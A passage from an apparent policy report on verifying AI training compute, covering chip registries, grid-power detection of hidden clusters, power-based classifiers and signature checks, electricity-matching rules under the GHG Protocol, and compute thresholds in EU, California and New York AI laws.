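The device is still only a design, and nobody has tested the whole arrangement in hardware. Cankaya and colleagues think a small team could build a demonstration in a few months. The arrangement requires a sealed site with no other way to communicate.

Other designs are at a similar stage. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* describes chips that could prove that no model above a limit had ever been trained on a particular set of them, but the proof would not cover chips outside the set. In 2024, Scher and Thiergart expected that one version could be ready to add to existing chips in less than two years, but judged that most of the methods in their survey needed years of research. A year later, Erben and colleagues wrote that the technology for the kind of monitoring Shavit proposed was not yet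 available.

Inspections of data centres and reports of violations by employees can make up for some of the missing technology. Baker and colleagues note that large AI projects tend to involve hundreds of people, any of whom might know about an undeclared run. Whistleblower programmes and interviews could start soon, but how well they work depends on how many people know about the run and how loyal they are.

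### Chips nobody has declared

Compute accounting covers only the chips that the verifier knows about. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes an international registry that would record every high-performance AI chip when it leaves the factory and whenever it changes owner or location. Outside auditors would inspect the sites, because a registry that nobody checks could become merely symbolic.

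Such a registry would have to be very accurate. Baker and colleagues cite an estimate that Nvidia would ship 1.5 to 2 million H100s in 2024. If one in a thousand chips were missing from a registry of 2 million, those 2,000 chips could perform 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP in a year at 40% utilisation. Registering only large clusters would leave bigger gaps. A 2023 US executive order required companies to report clusters that could perform more than 10²⁰ operations per second. At the H100's peak 16-bit rate, that threshold is about 100,000 chips, five times the size of the example cluster.

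Hidden chips still need electricity. According to Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, a secret cluster of 20,000 H100s would draw about 32 MW, and satellites can readily detect facilities above about 10 MW. But developers can increasingly split a training run across many small sites, so Parshall asks whether data from the American grid could reveal sites with only 16 H100s, the largest size that a draft treaty would leave unregistered.

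Each of these sites would use about 26 kW, including cooling, which is about as much as 20 households. A home with that load would stand out. So would most business premises, because a training site's load is steady day and night, while shops and offices mostly use less power when they are closed. Among 796 measured buildings that averaged more than 50 kW, only six had a similarly steady load. Utilities already look for hidden loads. In British Columbia, BC Hydro compared readings from different points on its network to find illegal cannabis farms that were stealing power, many of them probably about as large as a 16-chip site. It cut the thefts by more than 80%.

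It is harder to find chips behind the meter of a larger business. Parshall assumes that the host would need to use at least five times as much power as the hidden chips, which leaves about 235,000 possible sites in the United States. He then calculates how many random inspections a year would give a 95% chance of finding at least one hidden site within two years:

| Size of the hidden run | 16-chip sites needed | Inspections a year |
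|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 13 | 24,112 |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 131 | 2,649 |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | 1,313 | 267 |

Larger runs are easier to catch because they need more sites, and finding one site is enough to expose the operation. For comparison, OSHA, the American workplace-safety agency, does about 30,000 inspections a year. In Parshall's worst case, where small sites are hidden inside much larger hosts, the three figures rise to about 40,000, 6,700 and 800. An agency the size of OSHA could then miss a run of 10²⁵ FLOP but would probably catch one of 10²⁶.

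A 95% chance of discovery may not deter everyone. In Parshall's simple model, a rational operator cheats if the probability of being caught is less than gain / (gain + penalty). At 95%, the operator cheats if the expected gain is more than 19 times the penalty. That is conceivable for someone who thinks a frontier model would bring enormous power.

In the inspection figures, Parshall also assumes that every visit to the right site finds the chips. He leaves out sites that generate their own power off the grid, and newer chips would need less electricity for the same work. Most importantly, he assumes the inspectors can trust the grid data, which is plausible for a government looking for illegal computing in its own country. But a rival state would have to rely on figures from utilities that the suspected government might control.

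## How finely power must be measured to check computation

Clean-energy accounts and checks on computation can both use electricity meters, but checks on computation need much more frequent readings. Hourly matching needs only one reading an hour. A verifier with only a power meter needs about two readings a second to tell what a data centre's chips are doing, and some methods take hundreds of thousands a second from a probe on a single chip. More frequent readings reveal more about the kind of work, but no method tested so far can count operations accurately from power alone.

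### Energy totals

Every operation uses some energy, so a trustworthy meter ought to limit how much computation a chip can have done. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* starts from a simple model of a chip's power:

P = r × F + P₀

P is the power in watts, r is the energy per operation, and F is the number of operations per second. P₀ is the overhead power the chip draws whether or not it is computing. Summing both sides of the equation over a day or a year gives the total energy.

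The meter measures only power, P. Suppose a chip averages 300 W, of which 80 W is overhead. The meter reading would be the same whether the chip performed 200 trillion operations per second at 1.1 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) each or 100 trillion at 2.2 picojoules each.

The energy per operation does vary this much. On Nvidia's A100 chip, the researchers measured 1.10 to 2.19 picojoules per operation on 16-bit numbers, mostly because some values make more transistors switch than others. Across all the number formats they tested, from 8 to 32 bits, the range was 0.79 to 19.5 picojoules, a factor of about 25. The overhead also varied, from 63 W on a cold chip to 96 W just after heavy work.

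An energy total is a weak check on workload receipts. For 16-bit work, it might not even reveal that a counter had skipped every other operation.

### How much computation the meter could miss

The researchers turned these ranges into a bound on hidden computation. They assume that the verifier has confirmed that the declared work ran in its declared number format. Let h be the share of the chip's 16-bit capacity that the declared work used. The hidden computation, as a share of the same capacity, has to stay within two limits:

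energy limit = h × (2.19 − 1.10) / 0.51 + 41 / (0.51 × 312)

time limit = (1 − h) × 2

The energy limit comes from energy that the verifier cannot attribute. The declared work might have used 2.19 picojoules per operation or only 1.10, and the difference could have powered other operations at 0.51 picojoules each, the lowest energy per operation in the experiments. The second term covers the overhead, which is uncertain by 41 W after an allowance for meter error. Dividing by 0.51 × 312 converts those watts into a share of the chip's peak rate of 312 trillion operations per second. The time limit is the capacity that the declared work left free, doubled because hidden work could use the faster 8-bit format.

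As declared work increases, more energy is left unattributed but less time is free for hidden computation. The energy and time limits meet at h = 0.42, where hidden computation could reach 1.16 times the chip's declared capacity. In that worst case, the energy total rules out almost none of it.

The worst case may be unattainable, since it assumes that every unknown takes the value most favorable to the operator at once. The researchers therefore also tested a real schedule on a second A100. The schedule hid computation worth 0.41 of the chip's capacity while using the same energy as an honest run. At that level of declared work, the formula allows 0.72. The true maximum for a verifier with this information lies between 0.41 and 1.16.

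For idle chips with no declared work, h is zero and the formula reduces to the overhead term, 0.26. A warm idle chip can draw as much power as a cooler one working at about a quarter of its capacity, so power readings can support a claim that unexplained chips were switched off, but not that they were idle.

### Information that narrows the range

The bound falls quickly if the verifier knows more than the energy total. Each row of the table adds to the information in the rows above it.

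| What the verifier knows | Largest hidden share of capacity |
|---|---|
| The energy total, and that the declared work used its declared number format | 1.16 |
| How much energy the declared work takes, from re-running it at the same clock speed | 0.34 |
| That any hidden work resembles two measured pieces of a language model | 0.071 |
| That the chip was in use throughout, so its overhead was never that of a cold chip | 0.059 |

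By re-running the declared work, the verifier can use a single measurement of energy per operation instead of a twofold range. Some error remains because the verifier's chips differ from the operator's. Measurements on three more A100s were within 2–3% of the first, and the researchers assumed an error of 0.05 picojoules per operation. They suggest an error of 0.2 picojoules for chips from different makers, which would raise the bound from 0.34 to 0.54.

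The verifier also has to know the operator's clock speed, because a faster clock needs a higher voltage, which raises the energy per operation. No method of observing the clock from outside is ready for use. Without one, re-running the work leaves the bound at about 1, so in practice verifiers are still limited to the first row.

The third row depends on an assumption about the operator's aims. The operations that used the least energy in the experiments calculated nothing useful. A layer from a real language model used at least 2.53 picojoules per operation, about five times as much. If hidden work uses that much, the same unattributed energy can power far fewer operations. A meter cannot confirm that it does, and *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* presents the 0.059 figure as a case study rather than a general bound.

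Even this figure would be too high to check some limits on the earlier cluster of 20,000 H100s. At its peak 16-bit rate, the cluster could perform 6.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP in a year. If the A100 result held for this cluster, a hidden share of 0.059 would be 3.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The verifier could rule out a hidden run of 10²⁶ FLOP but not one of 10²⁵, because ruling out the smaller run would require showing that the hidden share was below 0.016. The A100 result may well not hold, because the researchers took their readings from the chip's own energy counter, and a meter on the power feed would also pick up cooling and power conversion. They also have not extended the bound to many chips on one meter.

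### The rhythm of a training run

An energy total doesn't show when the chips used the power, and that timing helps distinguish training from inference. In each training step, every chip first calculates adjustments to the model from its own share of the data, which takes a lot of power. The chips then exchange results, drawing less power until the next step begins. Because they all do this at the same time, the rises and falls in their power use add together.

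According to *EasyRider* (2026), ordinary cloud data centres run so many small, unrelated jobs that their total power changes slowly. But a large training cluster's power may drop by 80–95% within a fraction of a second, every few seconds. Ko and Zhu (2025), in *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads*, used published measurements to model these swings as cycles of about one second, with power high for 55–80% of each cycle. Inference has no such regular cycle, because the software adds and removes customers' requests at every step.

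Engineers have recorded such rhythms at real sites. *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?* (Cheerla and Yogarathnam, 2026) describes a year of fast measurements by Dominion, a utility in Virginia, that traced power swings to data-centre workloads repeating about 0.4 times a second. Engineers there had suspected that the grid was unstable. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (Ardestani, Piga and colleagues, 2026), which describes a 150 MW site with 83,000 chips, reports that Meta saw large swings when most of a cluster worked on one training job.

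Kimpson and colleagues tested whether a verifier could use this rhythm to find hidden training. They simulated a data centre in which 90% of the power went either to one large training run or to inference, and the rest to small training jobs. Their program cuts five minutes of meter readings into overlapping 16-second pieces and measures the strength of each frequency between 0.3 and 1.7 cycles per second. It then looks for a frequency that stays strong from one piece to the next, even if it drifts.

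Hot chips and congested networks change the length of a training step, and a test that allows for this drift detects runs much more reliably. A simpler test for a fixed frequency detected 98% of perfectly steady runs but only 23% of those with moderate drift. The tracking program detected all of the runs with moderate drift and at least 96% at every level of drift tested, with a false-alarm rate of 1%.

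In April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* noted that no published study had given a false-alarm rate for detecting training from power. A rate of 1% is too high for five-minute checks, because a day contains 288 of them and an honest operator would trigger about three false alarms a day. Kimpson and colleagues therefore combine a whole day's checks into one decision, with a false-alarm rate of about 0.1%. Combining checks also helps detect training that an operator tries to conceal. In the hardest case they tested, their program missed training in up to 73% of the five-minute checks but still detected 87% of the runs over a day.

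### Two readings a second

A meter generally needs more than two readings per cycle to show a rhythm. In the simulations, two readings a second gave nearly perfect detection, and one reading a second cut it to 33%. The fastest simulated runs, at 1.5 cycles per second, would generally need more than three readings a second. The program still detected them with two because a rhythm that is too fast for the meter shows up as a false, slower one. Meters that filter out these false signals would need about 3.4 readings a second.

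The meter must also avoid averaging for too long. If each reading is an average over τ seconds, a rhythm of f cycles per second shrinks to this fraction of its real size:

sin(πfτ) / (πfτ)

When power cycles once a second, averaging over half a second leaves 64% of the swing, while averaging over a full second removes it entirely because every reading covers exactly one high phase and one low phase. The simulated detection rate was 94% with half-second averaging and 32% with one-second averaging, even though the meter reported 20 times a second in both cases.

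An hourly reading covers about 3,600 cycles. By the formula, less than a ten-thousandth of the swing can remain in the hourly average, so a 10 MW rise and fall every second would change a data centre's average by less than 1 kW.

| Source of readings | Time between readings | Fast enough for a one-second rhythm? |
|---|---|---|
| Hourly electricity account | 1 hour | No |
| Meta's polling of electrical equipment, at its fastest | 3 seconds | No |
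| Slowest meter that worked in the simulations | 0.5 seconds | Yes, if it averages over 0.5 seconds or less |
| Recorders that grid companies use to study disturbances | 1/30 or 1/60 of a second | Yes |

Suitable recorders may therefore already exist near some data centres, and more are likely to be installed. NERC (2026), the body responsible for the reliability of the North American grid, issued an alert calling for fault recorders or similar instruments at large computing loads. It did so to protect the grid, and a verifier would still need access to the data. Fast grid data could also help find undeclared sites. *Detection of Synchronized AI Data Center Load Episodes Using SCADA Telemetry* (2026) points out that when a training run is spread over several campuses, their power use rises and falls in the same rhythm.

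### How far to trust the simulations

The 96% figure comes entirely from simulated power. Ko and Zhu could not test their training model quantitatively because companies do not share measurements of whole facilities. Kimpson and colleagues had to invent the inference half of the simulation and have not compared it with real readings. Cheerla and Yogarathnam found the same problem across the field, where almost all simulation studies of these swings use synthetic loads or computer logs instead of electrical measurements.

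Real training steps may also be slower than the simulated ones. *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* (2026) gives a range of one to ten seconds per step. The tracking program does not search below 0.3 cycles per second, so it would miss a run whose steps lasted longer than about 3.3 seconds. A verifier could extend the search to lower frequencies, but would then have to analyse longer pieces of the recording.

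Grid rules may remove the power pulses that serve as evidence of training. Southern Company, an American utility, limits a large customer's power swings to 10 MW at frequencies between 0.1 and 5 cycles per second. Meta has software that smooths its clusters' power to protect the grid, and Ardestani and colleagues report that it completely removed the training pulses in a test. An honest developer that followed such a rule could produce the same facility meter readings as one that did no training. Where batteries do the smoothing, a verifier could put its meter between the batteries and the chips.

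The program can also raise an alarm when nobody is training, because it detects a regular rhythm and some kinds of inference have one, such as processing a large batch of documents overnight. An A100's own power controls can produce a rhythm of 0.31 to 0.45 cycles per second, though Kimpson and colleagues expect it to fade in a large cluster because the chips' controls aren't synchronized.

Finding the rhythm does not reveal how much computation a run used. If a treaty allowed small training runs, a verifier who detected one would have to estimate its size from the energy total, with the uncertainty described above. The method is therefore much better for checking a claim that a site did no training than a claim that no run exceeded a limit.

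### Classifiers at the chip

Measuring power closer to the chip avoids some of these problems, because the reading excludes the power used by the cooling system and thousands of other chips. Researchers have used labelled power recordings to teach programs called classifiers to distinguish AI training from other work.

In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) used nine measurements that Nvidia chips already report, including power, temperature, memory use and clock speeds. They recorded these once a second during 1,404 runs on nine types of chip. Their classifier was 98.2% accurate at detecting whether a chip was training. Its accuracy was between 43% and 87% on the hardest disguised workloads, of kinds it had not been trained on.

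One reading a second is too slow to catch the training rhythm reliably, but this classifier can use eight signals besides power, including memory use and the total energy a job consumes. However, the operator's own software reads out the measurements. Rahman and Tajdari acknowledge that if the operator owns the chips, their method needs protected hardware that prevents anyone from altering or inventing the readings.

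A probe outside the chip doesn't depend on the operator's software. For *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the supply cables of one Nvidia H200 and took 10 million readings a second. They made 930 five-second recordings, covering 17 language models and 25 kinds of work unrelated to AI. Their classifier separated training, inference and other work with 97% accuracy on models that were not in its training data.

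The most recognisable part of training was the step in which the chip updates the model's parameters. Memory speed limits this step, so the rest of the chip is less active and its power draw dips. Most of the useful signal was below 20,000 cycles per second, and keeping only one in every 256 readings hardly affected the results, so a much cheaper recorder might work as well.

Gargiulo and Kulp also tested four ways of concealing training. When their classifier was tested on each one after learning from examples of the other three, it detected at least 99% of the training in three cases and between 48% and 88% in the fourth. Adding a rule that checks for the dip in power during updates raised detection in the fourth case to at least 98%.

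The accuracies of 97% and 98% are not directly comparable, because one classifier sorted work into three groups and the other into two, and the hardware differed. Both would produce many errors in a large data centre. Rahman and Tajdari report false alarms for 3% of non-training work. At that rate, a single check of 20,000 chips running inference would wrongly flag about 600.

### Comparing a chip with its declared work

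Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested a signature check in November 2026. In this method, the verifier records the chip doing only the work its operator has declared, and later raises an alarm whenever the chip does anything that looks different. Unlike a classifier, a signature check doesn't need to learn from examples of forbidden work, such as AI training.

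Kimpson's test used one H200 and a current probe that took about 200,000 readings a second, for 23.4 hours in all. The declared work was reading customers' prompts, generating answers and sitting idle. A program learned the normal patterns from one set of recordings. A second set determined the threshold, meaning how unusual a five-second stretch had to look before the program flagged it. A new stretch started every second, and the program sounded an alarm only after flagging three out of five consecutive stretches, so that a single odd stretch would not trigger it.

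Kimpson then hid training episodes lasting between 5 seconds and 4 minutes among the declared inference. The monitor detected all 188 episodes that the recording captured in full, though the alarm was already on when 47 of them began. When the monitor raised a new alarm, the median delay was 3.0 seconds.

The monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, but the chip was idle for most of that time. The test included less than half an hour of declared inference, so the real rate during inference could be as high as six false alarms an hour. A classifier trained on the same chip also caught all 188 episodes, with three false alarms during the declared inference.

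The main advantage of a signature check is that it doesn't depend on a classifier built elsewhere. Kimpson ran both of Gargiulo and Kulp's published classifiers on the new recordings. One mistook every stretch of prompt reading for training. The other made that mistake only 2.4% of the time but completely missed one of the hidden training runs. The verifier could not have known in advance which error to expect.

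An alarm from a signature check means only that the chip did something undeclared. When the chip ran undeclared work unrelated to AI, the monitor was in alarm 99.8% of the time. That is correct behaviour for such a check, but an operator who forgot to declare a routine job would look like one hiding a training run.

### When the reference recording is wrong

A signature check can be no more reliable than its reference, the set of recordings of declared work. Some mistakes in the reference are obvious. When Kimpson left out idle time, the monitor was in alarm for 99.97% of the chip's idle time.

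Other mistakes give no sign that anything is wrong. In one test, the program learned only from recordings of chips generating answers, but the recordings used to set the threshold also included idle time. The program rated idle time as very unusual because it had no examples of it, and this pushed the threshold so high that training fell below it too. The monitor missed all 188 hidden episodes and raised no false alarms, so an inspector would have thought it was working perfectly.

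An operator could deliberately cause a similar failure by training while the verifier records the reference. Once training made up about 5% of the recordings that set the threshold, the monitor no longer detected the hidden run that most resembled declared work. As in the accidental case, no alarm warned of the problem.

Kimpson recommends that the verifier control how the recording is made and spread it over several days. With a reference from a single day, the monitor flagged 29% of honest answer generation on other days. The verifier should also test the monitor periodically with known training work. The working monitor flagged all of this test work, while the accidentally blinded one flagged 0.17%. Such tests don't catch every fault, however. The monitor with 5% training in its threshold recordings missed the hidden run but still flagged more than 99% of ordinary training. The test work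 therefore has to resemble declared work as closely as the hidden work might.

### From one chip to a data centre

Nobody has tried a signature check on more than one chip. The model in Kimpson's experiment had 168 million parameters, about 1/2,400 the size of Llama 3.1 405B. The operator in the experiment did not adapt to the detector, but a government with a lot at stake could study it and keep adjusting.

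False alarms might be the first practical difficulty. If every chip in a 20,000-chip cluster had its own monitor, and each monitor produced one false alarm every 8.8 hours, inspectors would receive about 2,300 false alarms an hour. One alarm is far too few to estimate a rate from, but the calculation shows that each monitor would have to be very reliable. Checking only a random sample of chips, as in Shavit's design, would reduce the number of alarms.

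The verifier would also need physical access to the chips. Gargiulo and Kulp expect that inspectors would probably have to monitor the site continuously. They cite studies in which attackers used physical signals from chips to work out a model's architecture and parameters. A developer willing to share hourly electricity data might still refuse to let an outsider attach probes to its chips.

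## Reporting rules, their cost and who writes them

Probes and fast meters could give a verifier far more detail than any company now has to report. More detail costs money and reveals more about a business, so someone has to decide how much to require. The GHG Protocol has spent four years on this question for electricity, and its new rules are still unfinished. The main AI laws rely on a single figure for each model that the developer calculates itself.

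### From "as close as possible" to every hour

In its 2015 guidance, the GHG Protocol told companies to match certificates "as close as possible" to the time they used the electricity, but it didn't define how close, so matching within the same year became the norm. According to the GHG Protocol's *Scope 2 Public Consultation Feedback Summary* (2026), the formal revision of the guidance began in 2022. A working group of about 45 experts drafted proposals over two years, and the GHG Protocol's Independent Standards Board approved them for consultation in July 2025.

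The GHG Protocol's draft *Public Consultation Scope 2* (2025) would require large organisations to match certificates to their electricity consumption hour by hour. Hourly matching is itself a compromise, since grid operators adjust power stations every few minutes. The draft also includes several measures to make the rule easier to follow.

One was an exemption for smaller users, who could continue with monthly or annual matching. The draft did not set a threshold. The most common suggestion was 50 GWh a year within one grid region, an average of 5.7 MW, and others ranged from 5 to 500 GWh. The 100 MW data centre in the earlier example uses 876 GWh a year, so it would have to match hourly under any of these thresholds. One respondent cited figures from CDP, which runs a corporate disclosure system, showing that 7% of reporting companies buy more than 76% of the electricity. An exemption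 could therefore exclude most companies while keeping most of the electricity under the hourly rule.

Companies without hourly data could use a load profile, an estimate of how their consumption is spread over the day. The best profiles describe the particular site, and the crudest spreads the total evenly over all hours. Suppose a shop uses 20 kWh in each of twelve daytime hours and nothing at night, and buys 240 kWh of solar power, which arrives evenly over eight of those hours. Its true hourly score is 67%, but a flat profile gives 33%. A nightclub that buys the same solar power but uses its 240 kWh only after dark should score zero, yet the flat profile also gives it 33%.

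The GHG Protocol cites research indicating that flat profiles, which assume equal electricity use in every hour, come close enough to metered results to support credible matching during a transition. That may be true on average, but a nightclub could still claim solar power for electricity it used at night. A flat profile would be accurate for a data centre with constant demand.

A legacy clause would let existing long-term contracts keep counting under the old rules. Some respondents had contracts worth hundreds of millions of dollars, a few of which run until 2040. The most common proposal was to protect such contracts for 10 to 15 years. If the new rules took effect in 2030, some annually matched contracts could count until 2045. Most respondents wanted to include every contract signed before the rules took effect. Others preferred the publication date as the cutoff, because companies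 might otherwise rush to sign cheap contracts before the rules took effect.

### Who supported the proposal

The consultation ran from 20 October 2025 to 31 January 2026 and drew nearly 1,100 responses from 56 countries. Companies, industry groups and consultants sent 62% of them, and non-profits and academics sent 13%. The corrected August version of the GHG Protocol's *Scope 2 Public Consultation Summary* (2026) breaks down the answers by type of respondent. The table shows the percentage of respondents who rated each proposal 4 or 5 out of 5.

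| Respondents | Hourly matching | Deliverability | Exemptions from hourly matching | Legacy clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | 12 | 19 | 78 | 93 |
| Industry groups | 12 | 13 | 67 | 93 |
| Energy suppliers and utilities | 26 | 29 | 77 | 94 |
| Consultants | 33 | 48 | 78 | 87 |
| Academics | 48 | 46 | 71 | 91 |
| Non-profits | 49 | 55 | 84 | 84 |
| Data and software firms | 81 | 80 | 72 | 75 |
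| All respondents | 22 | 30 | 76 | 90 |

Companies made up almost half of those who rated hourly matching, but excluding them and industry groups raises support only to about 36%. Non-profits were nearly evenly divided, with 49% in favour and 45% against. A more balanced group of respondents would probably have been less hostile to the proposal without endorsing it.

The answers partly follow the respondents' interests. Data and software firms would sell the tools that companies would have to buy for hourly matching. Auditors are an exception. None of the six that responded supported the rule, although it would presumably bring them more work. Six is a very small sample, but other respondents also worried that auditors would struggle to verify load profiles.

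### What the new rule would cost

Among opponents of hourly matching, 87% feared it would discourage companies from buying clean energy voluntarily, and 86% objected to the administrative and auditing burden. Most of those who estimated the costs expected both internal work and outside services to become much more expensive.

Estimates of the cost of the electricity itself vary widely. Respondents cited models in which procurement costs rise by 50% to 200%, and a Brattle consultancy estimate that hourly matching costs $1 to $255 per MWh more than annual matching. Supporters replied that the draft doesn't require anyone to reach 100% hourly matching. A company could calculate an hourly score from the contracts it already has, and 70% to 95% is affordable in some markets, according to modeling.

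The supporters are right that reporting a score costs much less than raising it. However, many companies buy certificates to claim that they use 100% clean electricity. If the rule lowered that figure to 60%, some would pay more to return to 100% and others might stop buying certificates. The earlier studies could not show how many would stop.

Hourly matching could also affect companies' financial accounts. Companies can often keep a long-term electricity contract out of their profit-and-loss figures if they buy the power for their own use. Some respondents feared that the extra contract terms needed for hourly matching would end this treatment and make reported profits swing with electricity prices. Others expected no change for existing contracts. Only 155 respondents answered these questions, and auditors would have to judge individual contracts.

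Opponents also doubted that hourly matching would make reports more accurate, because nobody can trace electricity through a grid. Supporters replied that the rule only requires that the power could plausibly have served the customer. The supporters' argument is better, because a rule can exclude impossible claims, such as solar power at night, without proving where each megawatt-hour went.

### Several methods instead of one

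In July 2026 the GHG Protocol's board asked the working group to develop several market-based reporting approaches, reflecting "different theories of change". One theory is that simple rules keep more companies buying clean power, and that their combined purchases help the climate. The other is that stricter rules direct money to new plants and storage where and when clean power is scarce. The GHG Protocol acknowledged feedback that the draft, which combined a strict rule with many exceptions, might satisfy neither side.

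Allowing several approaches could end the deadlock, but the GHG Protocol would have to prevent companies from choosing whichever one gives them the best figure. In the solar example, the owner could report either 100% or 33%. Readers could compare companies only if each reported both figures or clearly named its method.

The timetable has probably slipped. In July, Argus Media's *GHG Protocol faces pushback on scope 2 reforms* (2026) reported that a second consultation was expected later in the year and a final standard in 2027. Business Renewables Centre-Canada, which represents buyers and sellers of renewable power, now gives the second quarter of 2027 as the consultation date. After the first consultation closed, the board took almost six months to set a direction, so a final standard in 2027 looks doubtful.

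The Science Based Targets initiative (SBTi), which approves companies' climate targets, released the final text of the second version of its Corporate Net-Zero Standard in June 2026. *'We think this is the sweet spot'* (Holder, 2026) called the two-year process behind it painstaking and at times fraught. The standard will require major energy users to disclose how closely their electricity use matches renewable generation hour by hour (Wright, 2026, *New climate standards could expose gaps in corporate '100% renewable' tariffs*). *Could new SBTi standards force corporates to overhaul their clean power claims?* (Holder, 2026) presents the accompanying guidance on 100% renewable targets as a possible turning point in how companies describe their climate action.

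Disclosure may be a good compromise. A company could keep its existing contracts and report an annual score of 100%, as long as it also published its hourly score alongside. Customers would see the difference without the GHG Protocol having to decide which score is correct.

### What AI laws require

AI laws use compute thresholds to determine which models need extra oversight. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025, sets the threshold at 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, uses the same threshold as California.

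| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit and threshold | More than 10²⁵ FLOP | More than 10²⁶ integer or floating-point operations | More than 10²⁶ integer or floating-point operations |
| Period | All of a model's training, with no annual reset | All of a model's training, with no annual reset | All of a model's training, with no annual reset |
| Boundary | One model, including the developer's later changes | One model, including fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material changes | One model, with a definition close to California's |
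| Recipient | The European Commission | The public for safety documents, and the state's Office of Emergency Services for serious incidents | The public for safety documents, and a new office in the Department of Financial Services for serious incidents |
| Means of checking | The Commission can demand documents and evaluate the model | The attorney general can seek penalties, and the law protects whistleblowers | The attorney general can seek penalties |

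Only the EU requires a developer to notify the authorities when its model passes a compute threshold. The developer must also keep technical documentation that includes the computation and time used for training, and hand it over on request. In California, a developer has to work out whether the law applies to its model but doesn't have to publish the number of operations.

All three laws start from the developer's own count, and even an honest count can put a model on the wrong side of a threshold. The European Commission allows a 30% margin, so a developer that estimates 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP could have used as much as 1.14 × 10²⁵, which is above the EU's threshold. The developer could lower the estimate further by leaving out computation that the rules require it to count, and the Commission might not notice unless it asked for the underlying logs.

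None of the three laws requires a developer to account for all its chips. The authorities can ask about a model they know of, but they don't receive the records needed to rule out an undeclared one. California's whistleblower protections may partly make up for this.

American federal rules have become looser. President Biden's 2023 executive order required developers to tell the government about very large computing clusters and models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. President Trump revoked it in January 2025, before a proposed system of quarterly reports had taken effect. In December 2025 he ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, which puts the California and New York rules in some doubt.

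### Auditing cloud customers

Export controls are another way to collect compute figures. In September 2026, Avellar and Grunewald proposed audits in which a cloud provider would use its allocation logs and bills to calculate each customer's FLOP, then compare the total with all the chip-hours it had billed.

Because the provider needs accurate bills, its records are more trustworthy than a developer's own, but a dishonest company could still falsify them. The audit also covers only rented chips, so a developer with its own data centres would escape scrutiny unless another rule applied to it.

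The audit would produce a total for each customer, but AI laws set thresholds for each model. Like other coarse totals, a customer's total is useful only as an upper limit on what that customer could have trained from scratch on those chips.

Even this limit fails if the customer uses several providers. It could perform 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP at each of three providers, moving the partly trained model from one to the next, and reach a total of 1.2 × 10²⁵ without exceeding 10²⁵ at any of them. Avellar and Grunewald therefore suggest that providers share information about customers, as American banks do to detect fraud.

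If a provider can't measure utilisation, the proposal allows it to assume a standard value. At a standard of 40%, the provider would report 7 million H100 chip-hours as about 10²⁵ FLOP, but a skilled customer that achieved 60% would have performed 1.5 × 10²⁵. The standard value should therefore be set high if the reports are used to check whether a customer stayed under a compute limit.

Restricting the audits to large customers in countries where illegal use is most likely would reduce the burden. The audits would also need a legal basis. As of July 2026, US export rules did not directly regulate access to chips through the cloud, although the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which enforces them, could set conditions when it licensed chip exports. Congress was considering the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS wider powers.

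BIS is also short of money and modern technology. Avellar and Grunewald would leave much of the work to accredited private auditors, but no accreditation system exists yet. These auditors would need to be hard to fool. In 2026, American prosecutors accused three men linked to the server maker Super Micro of smuggling chips to China. The men allegedly showed inspectors non-working replica servers with copied serial-number stickers, while one of them posed as an assistant from a local law firm.

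### Paying in money and in secrets

Clean-energy buyers worry most about the cost of new data systems and more expensive electricity. AI developers may find the data cheaper to collect, because the software that assigns jobs to chips already keeps logs and cloud providers already issue bills. Re-running work to check those logs can also take little computing time. The 74 spot checks in the earlier example would use about 0.04% of the 20,000-chip cluster's computing time for the year.

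Developers would probably worry more about their secrets. A list of jobs could show competitors which methods a developer was trying and how much it invested in each. Re-running a job requires the model, data and code, and anyone who stole the model would not need to train their own. An hourly electricity record reveals much less about a business, such as when a factory is running.

Detailed records don't all have to be public. A company can publish one hourly matching score while only its auditor sees the 8,760 readings behind it. A similar division for compute might look like this:

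| Who receives it | Possible content |
|---|---|
| The public | Which models passed each legal threshold, and how the developer divided its computing over the year |
| A regulator | FLOP for each model and training phase, with the counting rule and the method of measurement |
| Inspectors, on the developer's premises | Workload receipts, with the model, data and code for a random sample of jobs |

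Existing laws contain parts of this system. The EU's AI Act requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk while protecting trade secrets. California lets developers remove trade secrets and security details from their public documents. They must describe and justify what they removed, as far as they can without revealing the protected information, and keep the full version for five years.

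The drawback is that the public has to trust the regulator and the inspectors. Developers could make that easier by publishing a hash of their detailed records when they make them, so that inspectors could check the records against it if a dispute arose years later. Keeping the most sensitive records on the developer's premises would also prevent a break-in at the regulator from exposing every company's secrets at once.

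### Exemptions and gradual introduction

Size exemptions suit energy totals because small users add little to them. But they also give companies a reason to stay below the threshold. Some respondents to the GHG Protocol's consultation warned that a company just below it might delay installing electric-car chargers or divide its consumption among several legal entities.

A compute rule needs a different measure of size. SB 53 reserves its heaviest duties for developers with annual revenue above $500 million. This protects small firms, but revenue is a poor measure of risk because a well-funded start-up with no revenue could train a model as large as any of its competitors'. The chip count discussed earlier is a better basis for an exemption when the aim is to rule out large training runs, provided the regulator counts affiliated companies' chips together.

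Phasing in reporting raises a similar problem. Some respondents proposed letting companies apply the new electricity rules to half of their consumption first and the rest later, which would make the hourly figures more informative at each step. Partial records would be much less useful for checking a compute ceiling, because the unrecorded half of the 20,000-chip cluster's chip-hours could still be enough for a run of about 1.25 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

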